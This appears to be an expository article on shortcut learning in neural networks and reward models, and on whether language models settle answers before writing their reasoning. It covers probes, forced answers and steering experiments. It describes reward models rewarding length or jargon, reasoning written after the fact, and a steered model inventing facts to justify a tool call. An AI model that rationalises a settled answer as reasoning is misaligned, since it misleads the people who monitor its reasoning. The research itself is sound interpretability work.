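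3. Rules that also work on new pictures from the same source. One can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
4. The intended rule, shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The usual test, on a random sample held back from the same data, could not have revealed the problem either, because all three rules pass it. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network and note that a convolutional one, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

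### A reward model that learns length

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on pairs of answers, and annotators always chose the better one. The model can use two features. *L* is +1 if answer 1 is longer and −1 if answer 2 is longer. *C* is +1 if the content looks better in answer 1 and −1 if it looks better in answer 2. The longer answer is the better one in 90% of pairs, and the content feature picks the better one in 85%. The two are independent given which answer is better, so content is no more or less likely to be right when length is right. The difference between the two scores is

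r₁ − r₂ = w_L · L + w_C · C.

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This average is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals the actual probability that answer 1 is better, given *L* and *C*. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, the odds from independent features multiply. When both features favour answer 1, the odds that it is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.85/0.15), or 51 to 1. Since σ turns the logarithm of the odds into a probability, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the best weights are

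w_L = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and w_C = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73.

In 1,000 training pairs, the trained model then behaves as follows (the scores use unrounded weights).

| Features that favour the better answer | Pairs | Better answer's lead in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and content | 765 | +3.93 | right |
| Length only | 135 | +0.46 | right |
| Content only | 85 | −0.46 | wrong |
| Neither | 15 | −3.93 | wrong |

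Because 2.20 is larger than 1.73, the model follows length whenever the two features disagree. Content affects the size of the lead but never which answer the model picks. The model is right in 900 of the 1,000 pairs, the same number as if it had ignored content. On data where the longer answer is better only half the time, it scores 50%. A model that used content alone would have scored 85% on both datasets.

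The training worked correctly. Length and content disagree in 220 of the 1,000 pairs, and length matches the label in 135 of these, or 61%, so following length is the best policy for this data. More pairs from the same source would only make the estimates of the two weights more precise. This model would also score higher on held-back pairs than the one that uses content. Steinmann and colleagues list this among the general causes of shortcuts, noting that relevant features can be noisier than spurious ones, which makes the spurious ones better predictors in the data at hand.

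### Why an easy feature can beat a more accurate one

In the example, the model relies on length because it is the better predictor in the training data. Networks also learn to rely on cues that predict less well than a feature they could have used, because of how training proceeds.

Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let *m* be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The slope of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)), so each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. This probability is 0.5 when the answers are tied, 0.1 when the lead is 2.20, and 0.01 when it is 4.6. Pairs that the model already gets right with high confidence therefore have almost no further influence.

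At the start, every pair pushes with the same force, 0.5, so the average push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40 on the length weight and 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35 on the content weight. But this assumes that both features are equally prominent in the network's activations. Judging an argument is harder than counting words, so an early network may represent content only weakly, say as ±0.1 instead of ±1. The push on the content weight is then ten times smaller, and each unit of that weight moves the score a tenth as far, so content's contribution to the score grows a hundred times more slowly than it would at ±1.

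As the length weight approaches 2.20, the push from nine pairs in ten approaches 0.1 and the push from the tenth approaches 0.9, for an average of 0.18. The signal available for learning about content has fallen by almost two thirds, because length already accounts for most of the choices. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, the average push would fall to 0.02.

In this simple model, if training went on long enough, a content feature that was right 95% of the time would eventually outweigh length. A real training run may stop before that happens. A very large network may also memorise the exceptions, as Steinmann and colleagues point out, and then even those examples no longer push it towards the relevant feature.

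Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal account of it. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimisation method and several standard precautions against overfitting did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with blocking in animals, where an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food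 sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally good signal does too.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network can favor an imperfect cue over a rule that is always right. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The right label depends only on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is useful without the other. The third number is a cue that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the training examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The cue is easier to learn because the network needs only one number to use it.

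At first, the network's responses to the cue and to the true rule both grow by compounding, but the response to the cue has a large head start. Soon the output depends on the cue alone. The network then uses the cue to classify most examples correctly by a wide margin, which exponentially shrinks the training signal for the true rule. If exceptions are rare enough (λ far below 1/log *d*), then as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the cue and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data for the same network to learn the true rule if the cue were absent.

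The outcome changes if exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. The exceptions then counteract the cue once the network relies on it too heavily. In simulations with *d* = 100, several neurons learned the true rule after about 500 steps, though the cue remained in separate neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved the result only for rare exceptions. For a fixed share of exceptions, they offer simulations and an analysis of a single idealised neuron.

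How much easier does a cue have to be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a threshold for a linear model with one perfectly reliable feature of strength β_c and a cue of strength β_s that matches the label with probability α. The cue leads the learning if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

A cue that is right 90% of the time therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as strong as the perfect feature.

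In experiments with more realistic networks, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (its availability). Their core feature was right 90% of the time. When a second feature was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers then made pictures in which the colours of a circle and a square each hinted at the label. An ordinary image network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. This may explain why image classifiers so often rely on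 a photograph's background, which usually fills most of the picture, instead of the object.

How strongly a network favours easy features depends partly on the training method. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training on all the data at every step favours shortcuts in the long run, whereas training on small random batches favours the core features, because the randomness moves the network away from the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar still got a shortcut with random batches, but the two results may be compatible, because their batches were very large, which removes most of the randomness, and their theorem covers a training run of limited length. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies Muon, a newer optimisation method. In simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first,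 while an idealised version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed. That removes one kind of preference for simplicity, though the paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

More training data helps a model stop relying on a shortcut only under certain conditions. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, while a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives the shorter description after roughly 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the switch takes about 12,250 examples, and if it never fails in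 the data, no amount is enough. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that extra data can do harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

### Cues in preference data

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a public collection of conversations. They trained reward models on the altered data, starting from a language model they had already trained to favour the phrase. In the test data, they added the phrase to preferred and rejected answers alike with a probability of 30%, so it did not indicate which answer was preferred.

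A standard reward model trained and tested on the original data agreed with the annotators in 70.6% of pairs, while the one trained on the altered data agreed in 59.2%. On four other collections, average agreement fell from 59.7% to 53.9%.

The arithmetic from the length example accounts for most of the first drop. In training, only the preferred answer had the phrase in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one had it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When just one answer had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of ln 16 ≈ 2.77. A content feature that is right 70.6% of the time would get a weight of only 0.88. If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, 42% of test pairs had it in just one answer. A model that chose the answer with the phrase in those pairs, and matched the original model's accuracy on the rest, would score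 0.58 × 70.6 + 0.42 × 50 ≈ 61.9%. The measured accuracy is a little lower, perhaps because the phrase also left less signal for learning about content.

Yang and colleagues' own method lost only 1.7 points on the same test. It splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, bases the score on one, which they call causal, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the annotators' choices. But the phrase did predict those choices in the altered data, and nothing in that data marked it as irrelevant, so it is unclear why the method would keep it out of the score. The method also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may partly explain the result. A rival method that uses only such a limit lost 4.0 points.

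Natural skews are usually milder than planted ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. Annotators chose the answer with a list or similar formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest the same, and compared the verdicts of four reward models with the majority view of three people. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the people in more than half of the pairs. Formatting produced the least disagreement, about 15%, because people liked it too.

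By the earlier formula, a skew of 54.4% produces a weight of about 0.18, which any real difference in content would outweigh. But a verdict depends only on which score is higher, so even this small weight can decide between two answers with the same content. A slight tendency among annotators can then become a nearly uniform preference in the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar finding for length, where a slight skew in the preference data grew dramatically once developers trained chatbots against the reward model.

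The evidence that the skews caused these preferences is partly correlational, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the models further on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the data has some influence, but most of the disagreement remained.

### Judgments written after the fact

A program that predicts the outcome of a legal dispute is useful only before the decision, but the texts available for training are mostly judgments that courts published afterwards, which can hint at the outcome. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit such hints. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal. For each claim, the models received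 a short description and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the judgment by a language model, and had to predict whether the claimant won, lost, or got some other result. The prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude the outcome, but legal experts still found hints of it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

The measure was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three outcomes and averages the results. A perfect score is 100. The best model scored 62.27, while doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 51 using the same summaries. Nearly all the standard classifiers did better on claims with hints than on claims without them.

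The best model used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these, such as "claimant failed to", as revealing the outcome, and the researchers measured how much the best model depended on them.

| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones removed for the test | 60.85 |
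| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

The flagged phrases were nearly sufficient on their own, but removing them made little difference to the model. A feature can strongly influence a model and still be replaceable, because other features carry much of the same information.

Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still extract genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are gone, but their result supports this only weakly because the flagging was unreliable. When two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73% of them. One expert agreed with the language model on 67%, and the other on 53%. One of the flagged phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which everyone knows before the hearing. The flagging probably also missed some giveaways, which the retrained model could have used instead.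 Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, an Amazon hiring tool that had learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool inferred their sex from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

### Learning the right feature without using it

A network that follows a shortcut may have failed to learn the relevant feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. In the length example, the model has a good content feature that never changes a verdict. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that real image classifiers also often learn the relevant feature but give it too little weight.

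Kirichenko and colleagues used a standard set of bird photographs in which the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. An ordinary network was right 98.1% of the time on a mix of images like the training data, but only 74.9% of the time on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. The last layer of such a network does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations beneath it. The researchers retrained only this layer, using a small set of images in which the four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose to 92.9%, while accuracy on the original mix fell to 94.2%. They also tested the same method on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1% of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

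Another experiment supports the same reading. The researchers trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the hardest combination of bird and background, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94% on the harder of the two bird types. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had outweighed them. Its score for a whole image was close to the sum of a score for the background and a score for the bird, as with length and content in the worked example.

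These networks had the advantage of being trained on a large general collection of photographs before they were trained on the birds. Networks without this preparation can fail more completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. Every network trained on these images relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle made no difference. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that they could accurately identify the vehicle from the networks' activations when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them. When they replaced the vehicles with simpler pictures, they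 could recover the neglected feature even if the digit always matched the label.

This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, in which a network learns the true rule alongside the cue if there are enough exceptions, but hardly learns the rule if there are too few. Retraining the last layer can help only in the first case.

Retraining the last layer can still leave part of the shortcut in place. The standard image network that Kirichenko and colleagues tested went by shape in 21.4% of cases where texture and shape conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group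 but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also requires someone to know what the cue is so that they can assemble a balanced set.

A reward model also computes its score in a small final component, so it too could represent the quality of an argument and still base its score on length. Finding the right feature in a grader's activations therefore doesn't prove that its verdicts depend on that feature. Fein and colleagues obtained some direct evidence by identifying the direction in reward models' final activations that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removing it before the last layer computed the score. The models' bias for or against long answers shrank, with no loss of accuracy on the original answers. The same technique worked poorly on the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which suggests that not every learned bias is caused by a single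 badly weighted feature.

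## Is the verdict settled before the reasoning is written?

If a language-model judge's verdict is settled before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning it then writes is post-hoc. Readers can't tell this from the text, because a good argument for answer A looks the same either way.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6. Letting it reason at length first made little difference. In one run, the reasoning covered walking speed, the weather and effort, and mentioned where the car was parked only once, without pursuing it.

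The model may have settled on walking at the start, or it may have reasoned badly. To tell these apart, researchers interrupt the reasoning, examine activations from before the reasoning began, or change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Forcing an early answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models in the following way:

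1. Let the model answer a question normally, and split its reasoning into sentences R₁ to Rₙ.
2. Give the model the question again with only the first *i* sentences, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening characters of an answer.
3. Record the answer Aᵢ that the model gives. A₀ is its answer with no reasoning at all.
4. Repeat this for every *i*, and find the last point at which the answer changes.

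If A₀ to Aₙ are all the same, the reasoning never changed the answer. Many changes reverse within a sentence or two, so the researchers also computed a smoothed version that counts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. When it changed, the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The smoothed results for each task show variation that these averages leave out.

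| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool from a list | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it usually changed its answer in mathematics. Without any reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 percentage points in mathematics. The token counts seem to cover only the queries where the answer changed, so the figure for tools is probably based on about a dozen cases out of 1,000.

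An answer reached early can still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The answer never changed in 48.9% of cases, although only 5.2% of the final answers were correct.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with what a reader could learn from the reasoning of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning up to each point and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had indicated so far. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, well before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, forced answers and the monitor both started near chance and improved gradually.

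Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between how fast forced answers improved and how fast the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. GPT-OSS 120B showed a weaker contrast, with 0.334 on recall and 0.185 on science, so even on hard questions some of that model's reasoning may have come after the answer.

A forced answer shows what the model would output if stopped, but not whether it had already reached that answer. The model processes the interruption through all its layers before answering, and it may compute the answer only then. Similarly, a student told to stop writing in ten seconds will put something down, even if they were undecided when they heard the warning.

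Interrupting the reasoning can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to its content. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on reading a group conversation and deciding whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Cutting the model's reasoning short changed many decisions, but substituting neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without its usual reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time, and disrupting the format pushed it towards that choice. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the originals than filler did. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content had a modest effect, smaller than the simple interruption test suggested.

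### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information can be read from them. Researchers can apply it just before the model writes the first word of its reasoning, without interrupting the model.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied such probes to five ordinary chat models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, prompted to think step by step. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement followed from clues about the order of some objects.

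For each of 500 training questions, the researchers recorded the activations **x** at the last token of the prompt. They then let the model reason and answer, sorted the questions by its final answer, and averaged the activations in each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

**w** = **μ**_yes − **μ**_no.

The probe uses a direction **w** in the space of activations, which points from the typical "no" question to the typical "yes" question. To score a new question, the researchers computed the cosine of the angle between its activations and **w**. A high score predicts that the model will answer yes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen question it answered "no". The researchers shuffled which option was labelled A and which B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

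They also tested directly whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another GPT-5 edited it as lightly as possible so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives AUC as a range across the five models and everything else as an average.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed when reasoning corrupted |
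|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 | 6% | 32% |

The probes were almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning did little to improve accuracy. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing. Within that task, however, not every model fit this pattern. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65.4% to 89.6% correct, yet its probe had the highest AUC of the five. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its probe had the lowest AUC.

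The results for anachronisms show that a model can have an answer available before it writes its reasoning and still change that answer afterward. The models rarely needed their reasoning to reach the answer, and the probes could predict that answer almost perfectly. But when the reasoning pointed the other way, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases.

On logical deduction, removing the reasoning rarely changed a correct answer, even though the probes predicted answers poorly. The two methods can disagree because a linear probe reads one layer at one moment, while a model that must answer immediately can still do further computation. The removal test may also have been fairly easy, since the prompt still contained four worked examples with reasoning.

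Reasoning models can show early signals too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied tool calls, in which an assistant uses outside software, such as a weather service, instead of replying directly. They trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two collections of requests. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes predicted with an AUC above 0.9 whether the model would call a tool. This held for all four combinations of model and collection, and the AUC was above 0.95 in three of them.

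The AUC fell early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and then recovered to nearly 1.0 by the end. The decision read from the activations at the start matched the one read at the end more than 80% of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty before the model returns to its decision. The dip may also reflect the limits of the probe. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance during long reasoning, while probes that combined activations from many tokens could predict the answer.

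### Changing the answer by steering

Steering tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers add the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

**x**′ = **x** + α**w**.

The number α sets the strength of the push, which is towards yes when α is positive and towards no when α is negative. If the push changes the answer, the activations along that direction can influence the answer.

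The test needs a control because any large push can damage a model's processing. A model reduced to guessing on evenly balanced yes/no questions would change about half of its answers, even if the direction had nothing to do with them. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the models in random directions **r**, chosen so that

**r** · **w** = 0 and ‖**r**‖ = ‖**w**‖.

The first condition makes **r** perpendicular to **w**, so **r** contains none of the probe's direction. The second makes **r** and **w** equally long, so they change the activations by the same amount. A shorter **r** would be an unfair control, because **w** might change more answers merely by being larger.

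At high strengths, the random pushes changed around half of the answers, as expected from guessing. Pushes along the probe's direction were more effective for every model and task, most clearly in the larger models, which were more resistant to random pushes.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used a different control, a direction that separated true from false in an unrelated logic task. Steering with this direction changed none of the decisions about tools. At the strongest setting, steering with the tool direction changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the collection of requests and whether the steering was towards or away from a tool call. Surprisingly, steering worked better on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first. In one collection, steering it towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. The researchers steered the model throughout its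 response, so a longer response may have given the steering more chances to take effect.

The steered models often wrote arguments for their new answers. One of Cox and colleagues' models first answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly. After steering, it wrote that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. Another model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. In a sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, a language model classified 47 as having false premises but valid logic, and 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. Another 108 had both faults, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning in general as well as redirecting it. The classifications were somewhat unstable, since a second run gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

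Esakkiraja and colleagues describe a user who asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play the song, but when steered towards tool calls, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models classified the effects of this steering across a collection that included such requests. They agreed on 58 of the changed decisions, and in 53 of these the response relied on invented facts, settings or user intentions. Models can therefore write a case for a decision that an experimenter has imposed, but we cannot tell from this how often they argue for an already settled decision without interference.

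The timing of the push limits what these experiments show about early decisions. The researchers found the direction in activations from before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues also added it during the final answer, so the push may have changed the answer directly, without altering any earlier decision. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer. Pushing only once, before the first word of reasoning, would test more directly whether the decision made there persists to the final answer.

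Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect beyond the control on any task. They suggest that training teaches reasoning models to depend more on what they write. The large effects in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B show that this isn't true of every reasoning model and task. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer GPT-OSS 20B, but their probes predicted its tool calls accurately before it started reasoning, so the kind of decision seems to matter even within one model.

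### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent studied when an assistant should speak and found little sign that the model decides early. They trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations and, for comparison, a simple classifier on only the words of the conversation. Interrupting is more obviously appropriate in some conversations than in others, so if the classifier predicts the decision as well as the probes do, the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the model has already decided.

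Before the reasoning began, the probes reached an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the classifier that saw only the text. The difference was well within the variation between repeated tests. The probes' AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at the quarter, half and three-quarter points of the reasoning, and rose to 0.976 at the end.

By contrast, when a version of the same model was trained to decide without reasoning, its probe had an AUC of 0.997 at the end of the prompt, while the corresponding text classifier reached only 0.621. So linear probes can detect an immediate decision on this task when a model makes one. The result also supports Mendi and Bent's view that the reasoning model's decision developed while it wrote.

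Their controls were stricter than a simple held-out test. They chose the best layer using only the training data, and they compared conversations of the same type. The second control matters because the cases for speaking and for staying silent came partly from different sources, which a probe could otherwise learn to recognise. One of the collections that Esakkiraja and colleagues used may have the same problem. It combines a set of requests that no available tool can meet with a separate set of simple requests that a tool can meet. A probe might learn to tell the two sets apart, much as the Covid model in Vandenburgh's example learned to recognise the source of an X-ray.

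The late rise does not prove that the model decided only at the end. By then the model may have written its conclusion, and the probe may be detecting the effect of that text on the activations. The flat results before that point are also weaker evidence than they look, because Boppana and colleagues' linear probes failed during reasoning when more flexible ones succeeded. The experiment that tracked the decision through the reasoning used only 196 examples, and its conversations were reconstructed three-line extracts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what the text predicted, though it was much weaker than the signal at the end.

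### Why a successful probe does not prove a settled verdict

Suppose a judge decides whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. Half of the problems are easy and half are hard. After reasoning, the judge accepts 90% of the solutions to easy problems and 10% of the solutions to hard ones. A probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would predict the verdicts with an AUC of 0.90. It could do so before the judge had checked any of the solution, even if the judge had no leaning about that particular solution. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text can reveal that the probe is only detecting difficulty, provided the classifier can detect it too.

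A probe may also predict the verdict by detecting the facts that sound reasoning will use to reach it. For example, it can use activations that register an iPhone in a wartime scene to predict that a competent model will find an anachronism. The model may have already reached that verdict, or it may still need to compare the dates. A probe trained to predict final answers can't distinguish these cases, because the answer is the same in both.

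Cox and colleagues' interpretation is compatible with this. When they translated the directions found by their probes into words, some corresponded to general concepts such as "impossible", which are relevant to the task and enough to determine the answer in context. They do not think the probes found a signal meaning "my answer is A". Sound reasoning would use such concepts too, so steering along one of them could change the answer by changing the reasoning, as the false claim about Messi suggests. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because some steered models kept their true premises and still changed the conclusion. But steering that acted directly on the final answer could produce the same result.

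A model can really lean toward one answer early on and still change it while reasoning. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about printing an item in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1's activations at first favoured the answer that would be right in the older Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the probe's prediction and the written answer changed. Stopping the reasoning when the probe reached 90% would have left the model with the wrong answer. Across the recall questions, signs of reconsideration in the text were about half as common when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, which suggests that these signs often reflect real uncertainty.

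Jo's study of the car wash offers weaker evidence of the same kind. It used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle reported a leaning towards walking in 10 of the 16 runs that ended with walking and 5 of the 6 that ended with driving, compared with 4 of 23 unrelated texts. The runs that ended with driving, the right answer, may therefore have started with the wrong one. This is preliminary because there were only six such runs, and the oracle was very sensitive to wording. When tested on activations from the point where the model recommended walking, the oracle identified that recommendation in 11 of 16 runs if the question named both options, but in only 2 of the same 16 if the question was open-ended.

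### When a model commits to an answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose a definition of commitment that does not depend on a trained probe. It uses the probabilities the model itself assigns to possible endings. After each token *t*, they compute

δₜ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue at once with wording that means yes, and P(no) is the same for no. A positive δ favours yes. As with a reward model's scores, a lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88.

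The model commits at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and the preference never reverses before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens from that point until the answer appears. The commitment point can be identified only once the response is complete, because the preference could still reverse before then. It also depends on the wordings chosen for yes and no.

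The main experiments gave Qwen3-4B short arithmetic questions that required a verdict on the last of five lines. When the question was whether the sum of four numbers was even, the model committed after about 26 tokens, more than halfway through, and the verdict appeared after about 43, an average lead of 17 tokens. When the model had to compare two sums, the verdict appeared after about 37 tokens with a lead of 31, so the model usually committed within the first few tokens. Accuracy was 84% on the comparisons and 100% on the even-sum question. Eight of the wrong answers also met the definition, with an average lead of 19 tokens.

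A positive lead is therefore not enough to make reasoning post-hoc. On the question about even numbers, the model could have done the useful arithmetic first and then added a few lines as a formality. The early commitment on comparisons is more suspicious, because little written arithmetic could have contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the text written after commitment is unfaithful or has no effect.

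They also tried to change δ by steering. They could shift it slightly, but the final answers did not reliably change. So a quantity can track the coming answer closely without giving an experimenter much control over that answer.

Their probes' predictions of δ had correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96 with the actual values on the kind of prompt used to train them. When the researchers trained probes on the other prompts and tested them on a new wording of the question, the correlation fell to around 0.4. A probe trained on one version of a judge's instructions may therefore fail when a developer rewrites those instructions, even if the judge still reaches its verdicts in the same way.

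### Which verdicts come early?

The evidence for early answers is strongest where a model can recognise or recall what it needs, as with familiar facts, obvious anachronisms, the social acceptability of an action and the choice of a tool. For tool decisions, forced answers and probes give similar results in different models. Answers tend to develop later when the model has to combine several steps, as in numeric mathematics, logical deduction and difficult science questions. The decision about when to speak in a conversation also appeared late, although it needed no calculation.

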